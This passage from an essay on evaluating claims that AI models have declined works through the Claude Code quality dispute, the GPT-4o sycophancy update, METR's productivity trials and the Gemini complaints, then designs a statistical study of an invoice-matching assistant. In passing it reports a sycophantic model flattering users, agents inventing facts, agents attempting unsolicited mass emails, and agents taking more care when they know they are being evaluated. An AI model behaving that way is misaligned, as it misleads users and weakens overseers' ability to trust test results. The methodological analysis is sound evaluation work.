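The proposed cause was that the model had started to reason less. From 5 to 12 March, Claude Code gradually stopped showing its reasoning, so its length had to be estimated. Each block of reasoning has a coded signature that stays in the log even when the text does not. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by late February and 600 after 12 March. According to the report, the hiding of the reasoning "correlates precisely" with the drop in quality.

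The report's own weekly figures contradict this. Reads per edit had already fallen from 6.6 to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before any reasoning was hidden. That drop was over four-fifths of the total fall to 2.0.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, not how much the model reasoned. His reply answers the claim about March, but not the estimate that reasoning had shrunk by two-thirds in February.

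Cherny pointed to two other changes to explain the fall. On 9 February, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. On 3 March, the default effort setting, which influences how much the model reasons, dropped to medium. Only the first change came early enough to explain a fall in February.

On 23 April the company published a fuller account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It attributed the problems to three changes to the product and said the API, which developers use to send requests directly to the models, was unaffected.

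| Change | In effect | Overlap with the analysed logs |
|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | From 4 March onwards |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The last seven days |
| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | None |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report "align closely" with these three causes, but the dates don't support this. The third change came about two weeks after the logs end, and the second came after the period in which reads per edit averaged 2.0. Only the first change, to default effort, could have contributed to that figure, and most of the fall in reads per edit happened before that change.

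Adaptive thinking fits the timing better, but the April account doesn't mention it. Cherny provided some evidence that it was at fault in a later comment about five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all run at high effort. He reported that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off as a temporary fix. One user replied that this made a huge difference, and another that the results were just as poor.

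Five transcripts from a dissatisfied user can't show how often a turn without reasoning goes wrong. Cherny didn't report how many such turns went well, and there may have been many on easy steps.

### How much the logs can support

The fall in reads per edit may also have come partly from the kind of work the agent was doing. In the first few days of the logs the agent read 21.8 files per edit, and the following week it read 6.3. That drop was larger than the one behind the complaint, but it happened during what the report calls the good period. An agent reads a lot while exploring unfamiliar code and edits more once it has covered the relevant files.

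The good period also makes up only a small part of the data. The report's percentages imply that it contains about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the two later periods. According to benvanik, Claude had accidentally deleted most of the logs from January, which would have made a better baseline. February's records have gaps too. Every prompt needs at least one request to the model, but the report lists 5,608 user prompts that month and only 1,498 requests, so its claim that requests rose 80-fold in March is unreliable.

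Part of that rise was deliberate. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then increased this to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Someone supervising that many agents will interrupt them for different reasons than someone working closely with one. The extra sessions can't explain the February fall in reads per edit, but they may explain some of the later decline.

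The user also had a script that forced the agent to keep working whenever it tried to stop with a phrase such as "known limitation" or "should I continue?". The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote it in response to the problem, adding each phrase after an incident, so it may not have fired earlier because it didn't exist yet. The report doesn't mention running it on the older logs.

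The report also tests a popular theory that Claude did worse during US working hours, when demand was high. After 8 March the opposite was true, with an estimated 589 characters of reasoning per block in working hours and 485 at other times. The report still concludes that reasoning depended on load, because its length varied more from hour to hour than before. The longest hourly median was 8.8 times the shortest, up from 2.6 times. But the longest median came from an hour with only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the ratio is again 2.6.

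These problems weaken the explanation more than they weaken the complaint, because the agent did edit more files without reading them first and the user interrupted it more often. But neither measure is a failure rate, and by the clustering formula, even 6,852 sessions from one user are poor evidence about how other users fared.

### Why the tests missed the Claude Code changes

Anthropic's tests had detected an effect of the first change. At medium effort, the model did slightly worse but responded much faster, and the company judged this a good trade for most tasks. Many users disagreed. The dispute was more about how much the change mattered than about what it had done, and Anthropic later called its decision "the wrong tradeoff".

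As in the 2023 dispute over GPT-4, a change in behaviour did not mean a loss of capability, since users could turn the effort back up. One Hacker News commenter lost about a day of work to the new default but reported no more terrible sessions after setting effort to the maximum. However, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who used the maximum setting and still found Claude "extremely sloppy". The bug that deleted earlier reasoning was active for part of the period he described, the first half of April, but nobody has shown that it affected his sessions.

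That bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and few tests would include such a pause. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from the engineers who were trying to reproduce it. Once the engineers knew what to look for, Anthropic's newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug when given the faulty code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

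The instruction to keep messages short had passed several weeks of testing. When Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A few drops will appear by chance in many evaluations, but a drop of the same size in two models is less likely to be an accident. Anthropic didn't publish the number of tasks, so outsiders can't calculate the margin of error.

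All of this comes from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can see which requests each change affected or how much worse the answers were. InfoQ mentions user complaints that Anthropic's account leaves out, such as Claude Code handing jobs to the cheaper Haiku model. One user reported that the instruction to be brief was still there after Anthropic claimed to have removed it.

Anthropic's motive for reducing the model's reasoning is also disputed. The company denies that a shortage of computing power was a factor, but Nolan gives reasons to doubt this, including outages and tighter usage limits. Anthropic said it wanted to give customers faster answers and lower token use. Less reasoning also saves the company money, so we can't tell from the change alone which reason mattered most.

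Users were right that there was a problem. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models themselves were not to blame. Laurenzo's report was probably right that reduced reasoning contributed to the problem and wrong that hiding the reasoning caused it. The size of the effect across all users and the cause of most of the fall in reads per edit are still unknown.

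### A GPT-4o update that users liked in testing

In the Claude episodes, tests missed a fault because its average effect was small or because it appeared only under unusual conditions. With GPT-4o, one of the tests favoured the version with the fault.

OpenAI released an update to the model in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

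OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard evaluations generally looked good before the release. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of users on the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either. It released the update because it gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B results than to the testers' concerns.

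A/B tests that measure user approval are a poor way to detect sycophancy. People often enjoy agreement and may give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages a bad decision, so a more sycophantic model can score higher. Testing more users would measure approval more precisely but would not remove this bias.

The update had also introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial separately. It calls this an early assessment and hasn't published a test that isolates the cause. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more generally that desirable qualities, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects.

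The testers correctly sensed a problem, even though they couldn't name it, and OpenAI has promised to give such judgments more weight. But one correct warning doesn't show how reliable these warnings are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it hasn't published how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

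Users can also overestimate how well a model works for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the best-known example, a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on large, established projects that they had worked on for an average of five years.

The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent, but tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

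On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80.

 

The developers could not directly notice the mistake, because they did each task only once and nobody saw how long it would have taken under the other condition. People who complain that a model has gotten worse have the same problem, since they can seldom try today's task on the old version.

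The slowdown finding is now dated. It applied to early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code very well, and its margin of error ran from a 2 percent to a 39 percent slowdown. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both margins of error include no effect.

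METR considers even these estimates unreliable because of a selection effect. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

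Suppose AI halves the time for 50 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 50, for an average saving of 25 percent. If the developer withholds 30 of the tasks where AI helps from the study, the researchers will measure an average saving of only about 14 percent.

One developer also completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI, and some who ran agents in the background found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and larger than in early 2025, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much larger. The first trial's finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed may hold up better than its measurement of that effect. That misjudgment is still a reason to distrust self-reported time savings, although nobody knows whether developers misjudge newer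 tools by as much.

### Twice as many code changes at one company

Researchers can study records of developers' ordinary work instead of asking them to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer, meaning proposed code changes that were accepted.

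The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Early adopters had been unusually productive before they used AI, so comparing them directly with other developers would have been misleading. He et al. instead compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also tracked coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed over the same months.

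Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The company as a whole came close to its target in April 2026. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger, so splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain it either.

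This doesn't contradict METR's first trial, because the tools were newer, the developers chose when to use them, and pull requests per month are a different measure from time per task. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, including no limits on AI use, and He and colleagues suggest treating the result as an upper bound. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

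Output came closest to double in April 2026, when complaints about Claude Code, by then the company's main AI tool, were at their height. The problems evidently didn't stop this company from producing more code, but output might have risen further without them, and a count of pull requests can't show whether the hardest work suffered. The researchers also found no clear jump in the gain after any of three major model releases, although developers had widely described two of them as a step change. The researchers couldn't see which model each person used, so they may have missed a real improvement.

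The quality of the added code is harder to judge. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of follow-up fixes. But each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. A flat reversal rate may mean that the code was as good as before, or that reviewers were noticing fewer of its faults.

The study by He and colleagues didn't measure releases, so the company could have doubled its pull requests without delivering twice as much to customers. Similarly, a developer who reports getting twice as much done may have written twice as much code without producing twice as much finished software.

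### Is Gemini getting worse?

A dispute over Google's Gemini was still unresolved in late 2026. After Reddit users complained that it was getting "dumber", the website Android Authority asked its readers whether they felt Gemini had got worse in recent months. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports more than 1,200 votes. Over 60 percent said yes, just under 20 percent said no, 14.6 percent weren't sure and 5.6 percent didn't use Gemini. Among those who used it, almost 65 percent thought it had got worse.

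Those shares account for every vote, so the poll apparently gave readers no way to say that Gemini had improved. Walker takes the unsure answers to mean no noticeable change, but some of those readers may not have known whether Gemini had changed.

The voters also decided for themselves whether to take part. If only a quarter of users thought Gemini had declined, but they were five and a half times as likely to vote as everyone else, about 65 percent of voters would still report a decline, no matter how many people voted.

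One reader estimated that answers had become about one-fifth as comprehensive and concluded that Google was using less computing power. Shorter answers are easy to notice, but they could equally come from a new instruction to be brief, like the one in Claude Code. Another reader compared Gemini unfavourably with Claude, but Gemini can look worse beside an improving rival without having changed.

The known cases probably overstate how often users are right when they report a decline. Users were right in both Claude episodes, but those episodes are well documented partly because Anthropic found faults and published them. A company that investigates complaints and finds nothing has less reason to write a detailed account.

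The evidence lacks a comparison between the old Gemini and the new one. Someone with saved prompts and dated answers from before the alleged decline could ask the same questions again, several times each, and have people grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which. Since Gemini runs in many Google products, users would also have to specify which product, subscription and model their complaints were about. Even if the answers clearly differed, no one could identify the cause without Google's record of what it had changed and when.

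## Designing a single-workflow study that supports stronger claims

The Gemini dispute is hard to settle because nobody planned a comparison before the complaints began. A team that plans ahead can learn much more from one workflow, often with little extra effort. Suppose a firm wants to know how reliably an AI assistant matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders. About 30 invoices arrive each working day. The assistant finds the order for each one, then either approves the payment or passes the invoice to a clerk. The firm and its results are invented.

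### Fixing the claim and the success rule

Before the count starts, the firm writes down the claim that the current version of the assistant, with its current prompt and settings, fails on fewer than 5 percent of invoices from existing suppliers. Otherwise, a manager who likes the result could later present it as proof that the assistant can run the accounts department.

The firm also has to define a failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's closing message from the state of the records, so an approved invoice should count as a success only if the payment system shows the right order and amount. Pan and colleagues count stopping to ask for help as reliable behaviour when a system lacks the information it needs. But if every handover counted as a success, an assistant that handed every invoice to the clerk would look perfect. The firm therefore counts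 a handover as a success only if the clerk also needed information from outside the invoice and the order.

Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The firm can check for this agreement on 20 old invoices. Even a clear rule can lead to the wrong verdict. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the written rule because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. The firm should list such cases separately and keep its rule for the main count, since changing the rule midway would let it choose its own failure rate. Medical researchers often leave themselves this freedom. In *A methodological review of randomised n-of-1 trials*, Hawksworth, Chatters and colleagues (2024) examined 74 studies that tested treatments within individual patients and found that 35 didn't define what would count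 as a response to treatment.

Kapoor and colleagues also advise dry runs, which expose faults in the scaffold and hidden assumptions about the task. The firm can do these runs on last month's invoices in a copy of its payment system, fix what breaks, and then freeze the setup. If it has to change something after the count begins, it should start a new count and report both.

### Taking invoices in the order they arrive

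The firm studies the next 60 invoices from a date it chose in advance. Staff who picked the invoices themselves might avoid messy ones, or seek them out to catch the assistant making mistakes. If the firm has to exclude an invoice, it keeps the invoice on the list and records the reason. *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic*, a study of patients with severe behaviour problems, likewise screened all 158 patients admitted over four years, included 98, and gave reasons for excluding the other 60.

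Consecutive sampling can change a result substantially. *Recent developments and future directions for competing stimulus assessments* (Breeman, Irwin Helvey and Greer, 2026) discusses two reviews of a test used to find toys or activities that can displace a patient's harmful behaviour. The test found at least one in 92 percent of published applications. Other researchers reviewed every application in an inpatient programme, whatever the result, and found that the figure was 47 percent.

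The inpatient programme also saw more patients with types of behaviour that are hard to treat, so selective publication isn't the whole explanation. But even for the easier types, the test worked in only about 60 to 67 percent of applications. The 92 percent came from 26 applications, so some of the remaining gap may be due to chance.

Sixty consecutive invoices cover only two days and might miss the month-end rush. Taking every tenth invoice for four weeks would also produce 60, and would still prevent anyone from hand-picking them.

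### What to record

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides an agent's record into inputs, execution and outputs. The checklist below applies that division to the invoice study and adds items that Pan and colleagues recommend, such as permissions, severity and corrective actions.

| Record | For each invoice |
|---|---|
| Place in the series | Arrival number, and the reason for any exclusion |
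| Version and settings | Dated model name, reasoning effort, scaffold version, and the date of any change |
| Instructions | Full prompt, and any notes the assistant saved from earlier invoices |
| Steps | Documents read, tools used, permissions checked, records changed |
| Human intervention | Who stepped in, when, why, and what they did |
| Cost | Model charges, running time, and clerks' time |
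| Result | Each grader's verdict, the money at risk, and any correction |

If a clerk corrects the assistant halfway through an invoice, the final payment may be right even though the assistant would have failed alone. The firm should therefore report both how often the assistant succeeded without help and how often the whole process succeeded.

Reading logs afterwards may catch an error too late, as it did with the phone number that the App Store agent invented. Kapoor and colleagues, who also mention agents in another project, AI Village, that tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, suggest having a separate agent watch the main one as it works. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses the term "scanners" for automated methods of finding patterns in logs, either live or afterwards. A live scanner could hold any payment above $10,000 until a clerk approves it.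 If this stops a wrong payment, the assistant has still failed, even though the firm has lost nothing.

Two people then grade every result independently. The firm mixes in 60 invoices that clerks matched and removes anything that identifies who did the work, so that the graders don't favour or penalise the assistant. The clerks' invoices also provide a human failure rate for comparison. At five minutes per invoice, grading all 120 would take each person ten hours.

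High agreement between the graders may mean little when failures are rare. If each grader marked two of the assistant's 60 invoices as failures at random, they would still agree on about 94 percent. The firm should check whether the graders marked the same invoices and have a third person settle any disagreements.

Publishing the logs lets outsiders check the account, but invoices contain names, prices and bank details. Pan and colleagues accept protecting sensitive content as long as enough remains to reconstruct what happened. The firm could replace suppliers' names with codes, publish each invoice's steps and grades, and let an outside auditor read the originals.

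### What 60 invoices can show

Suppose the assistant fails on two of the 60 invoices, or 3.3 percent. If the invoices are independent, the 95 percent interval for its failure rate f runs from about 0.4 to 11.5 percent. At the upper limit, two or fewer failures would have only a 2.5 percent chance:

(1 − f)^60 + 60f(1 − f)^59 + 1,770f²(1 − f)^58 = 0.025

At the lower limit, two or more failures would have only a 2.5 percent chance:

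1 − (1 − f)^60 − 60f(1 − f)^59 = 0.025

The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim that the assistant fails on fewer than 5 percent of invoices. If the same share failed in a sample of 900 invoices (30 failures), the interval would narrow to about 2.3 to 4.7 percent and support the claim. Collecting 900 invoices would take six weeks. Both intervals apply only to this workflow and this version of the assistant.

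Invoices from one supplier usually share a layout, so they may not be independent. If the 60 invoices come from 12 suppliers, five each, and a fifth of the variation in results is between suppliers, they are equivalent to about 33 independent invoices under the clustering formula. The upper limit then rises to about 16 percent.

Repeating some invoices shows whether the failures are persistent. The firm picks 20 of the 60 invoices at random and runs each four more times in a copy of the payment system, restored to how it was before the invoice arrived. It does the same for the two invoices that failed. If one of them fails every time, the assistant probably can't handle that kind of invoice. If the other never fails again, the cause may have been chance variation, which the firm could often catch by running every invoice twice and comparing the answers. The repeats don't increase the sample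 of 60. Replacing the original failures with their repeats would make the assistant look more reliable than it is, because most of the successes weren't rerun and so had no chance to fail.

People can still disagree about what such results mean. Kirgis and colleagues argue that open-world evaluations are most persuasive when people with differing views conduct them. AI as Normal Technology proposed adversarial collaborators, who would serve that purpose. Critics who join before the study begins can influence the task and the grading rule instead of only objecting to them afterward.

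In the invoice study, the manager who bought the assistant could work with a clerk who expects it to fail. They would agree on what counts as a success and write down the failure rates they predict. The manager might predict 2 percent and the clerk 15 percent. If the invoices are independent, two failures in 60 would be strong evidence against the clerk's prediction and consistent with the manager's.

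### Switching a condition on and off

The firm may also want to know what causes the failures. Suppose it gives the assistant a directory of suppliers and failures fall the next week. The directory may have helped, or that week's invoices may have been easier.

Psychologists have the same problem when they treat one person, and they developed single-case experimental designs to deal with it. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (Tate, Perdices and colleagues, 2016) defines these as studies in which researchers deliberately change a condition across several phases and measure the outcome repeatedly throughout. Under professional guidelines, researchers should demonstrate the effect at least three times. A single change from off to on is not enough, because something else may have changed at the same time.

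In a reversal design, the firm runs the workflow for two weeks without the directory, two with it, two without it and two with it again. If failures fall each time the firm adds the directory and rise when it removes it, coincidence would have to explain all three changes. Users who blamed Claude Code's adaptive thinking for their problems could have tested this the same way, by repeatedly switching the feature off and on and recording the results.

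Reversal doesn't work if the effect lasts after the condition ends. Clerks who have learned to write clearer purchase orders won't forget how when the firm withdraws the training guide. A multiple-baseline design avoids this by starting the change at different times for different parts of the work. The firm could introduce the guide for domestic orders in week three, foreign orders in week five and service contracts in week seven. If failures in each group fall only after the guide is introduced for that group, a general improvement in that week's invoices is unlikely to explain the drop.

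Researchers disagree about whether the groups have to run at the same time. Recent textbooks consider the design weaker when the groups run at different times, because researchers can't check whether an outside event affected the groups that were still waiting. In *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations*, Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues (2022) reply that this view undervalues the repeated before-and-after comparisons within each group. The firm can avoid the dispute by running all three groups at the same time.

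These designs can identify a cause within one workflow, but a single-subject experiment has no generality until researchers repeat it with other subjects, according to *The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research*. In a consecutive controlled case series, researchers do this systematically by running a single-case experiment on every eligible case they encounter and reporting them all, whatever the outcome. ICN (2020), in *The Consecutive Controlled Case Series*, summarises a paper by the psychologist Hagopian that recommends the method for studying how far a finding generalises and why outcomes differ. *A scoping review of consecutive controlled case series studies* covers 76 examples, with a median of 20 participants.

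A consultancy that installs invoice assistants could run the same on-and-off test for each client in turn. Tests at twenty clients would provide evidence about differences between workflows, though the results might not apply to firms that would never hire that consultancy.

### Testing a suspected decline

If the provider releases a new version that the clerks think is worse, and the old version is still available, the firm can switch between the two in random order. The medical equivalent is an n-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates between treatments. Daza (2026) notes in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* that business researchers call this a switch-back experiment.

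The firm pins both versions by their dated names and keeps the prompt, settings and scaffold the same. It then draws lots to give each version six of the next 12 working days, without telling the clerks which one is running. There are 924 ways to divide the days, so if the versions were equally good, the chance that the new version would get the six worst days would be one in 924. The random order also prevents a gradual change in the invoices from consistently favouring one version.

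With 30 invoices a day, each version handles 180. If the invoices are independent, this is enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 3 to about 10 percent four times out of five. The study would usually miss a smaller rise.

The test also assumes that there are no carry-over effects, where one version's work affects the other's. For example, the new version might save misleading notes that the old one reads the next day, or leave it a backlog of difficult invoices. Clerks who see many errors on Monday may also check more carefully on Tuesday.

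Suppose the new version always fails on 9 percent of invoices. The old version normally fails on 3 percent, but on 9 percent the day after the new one runs. If the order is random, about half of the old version's days come right after a day on the new version, so its average failure rate rises to about 6 percent. The measured difference is then about three percentage points instead of six. Carry-over can also increase false positives, as it did in the simulations in *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials*, especially in n-of-1 trials.

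Medical researchers often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period, so the earlier one can wear off. Hawksworth and colleagues found washout periods in 43 percent of the trials they reviewed. The firm can limit similar carryover between versions by giving each version its own notes, clearing the backlog before each switch, and switching weekly while leaving out the first day after each switch.

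Longer periods reduce carry-over but leave fewer periods to compare. The median trial in that review had six periods. With three for each version, there are only 20 possible orders, so even a result where the new version had the three worst periods would happen by luck 5 percent of the time. *Experimental Design When N Equals One* (2026) treats the probability of switching at each step as something researchers can optimise for the effect they want to measure.

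The firm should also choose its analysis before it sees the results. Daza describes a trial in which two researchers deprived themselves of sleep on random nights to see how it affected their blood sugar. For the one who collected enough data, the planned analysis found a small increase (p = 0.023), but after the researchers adjusted the model, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.66). The adjusted model may have been better, but a firm that chooses between two such analyses after seeing the results can pick the one that supports the conclusion it prefers.

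If the assistant doesn't need to talk to anyone, the firm can avoid switching by replaying saved invoices through both versions in separate copies of the system. Suppose the failure rate has risen from 3 to 6 percent, with 4 percent of invoices changing from success to failure and 1 percent from failure to success. By the paired formula, the firm would need about 440 saved invoices for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. If it sent each invoice to only one version, it would need about 745 invoices per version.

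### From one failure to a measured rate

Suppose the persistent failure in the original study of 60 invoices was an invoice that covered two purchase orders, and the log shows that the assistant found the first order, assigned the full amount to it and stopped looking. This suggests the hypothesis that the assistant often fails when an invoice covers more than one order.

The firm shouldn't redesign the assistant yet. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold. It made broad changes that gave too much weight to a single sample and didn't fix the main problems.

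The firm collects 40 other saved invoices that cover several orders and 40 that cover one, with a correct answer for each. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and including cases where the behaviour under test should not occur. Without the single-order invoices, the firm might approve a fix that made the assistant look for a second order every time. The firm leaves the original failure out of the test because it suggested the hypothesis, and counting it would bias the result.

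Suppose the assistant fails on 12 of the 40 invoices with several orders and on one of the other 40. The failure rate for the difficult kind is then 30 percent, with an interval of about 17 to 47 percent. The combined rate of 16 percent doesn't apply to the firm's ordinary work, because the firm deliberately included so many difficult invoices. If they make up 5 percent of what normally arrives, the estimated overall rate is:

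0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2.5% ≈ 3.9%

Invoices with several orders account for 1.5 points of this, so even a perfect fix would leave most of the failures.

After a fix, the firm can rerun the 80 tasks whenever any part of the system changes. The set then becomes what Anthropic calls a regression suite, which should have a pass rate close to 100 percent. If a capable model fails a task on every attempt, the firm should check the task first, since Anthropic finds that the task is more often at fault than the agent. Kapoor and colleagues likewise suggest using open-world evaluations to find tasks that agents can't yet do, as a first step towards new benchmarks.

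### Whether controls make the work less real

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations give up control to make the task more realistic. Someone could therefore object that adding controls turns a firm's case study into a small benchmark and loses the realism that was the reason for doing it.

Many of the controls don't change the work. The assistant handles the same invoices whether or not the firm writes down a claim, samples the invoices in order, keeps a log or hides the version from the graders. Clerks may take more care when they know about the study, but the firm can reduce this effect by logging for several weeks before the count begins.

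It is harder to decide whether to tell the agent about the study. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent, because they think hiding an evaluation from frontier models is increasingly futile and because a success demonstrates the capability either way. The second reason doesn't apply to reliability, because an agent that takes more care during an evaluation will fail less often in the study than afterwards. The firm doesn't need to tell the assistant about the study, since the invoices are real and the logging can run in the background.

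The objection is stronger against freezing the version, clearing the assistant's notes and replaying old invoices. If the assistant normally learns each supplier's habits, the failure rate measured after clearing its notes won't reflect normal use. Suppliers also can't answer the assistant's questions during a replay. The firm can use live work to estimate the failure rate and replays to investigate causes. To check how much realism the replays lose, it can replay the 60 live invoices and see where the results differ from the live ones by more than the assistant's usual variation between runs.

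Long projects allow fewer of these controls, since few teams could afford 60 attempts at something like Carlini's compiler. But a team making a single attempt can still write down its claim, record every intervention and release the logs, which takes little extra work and doesn't make the project less realistic.
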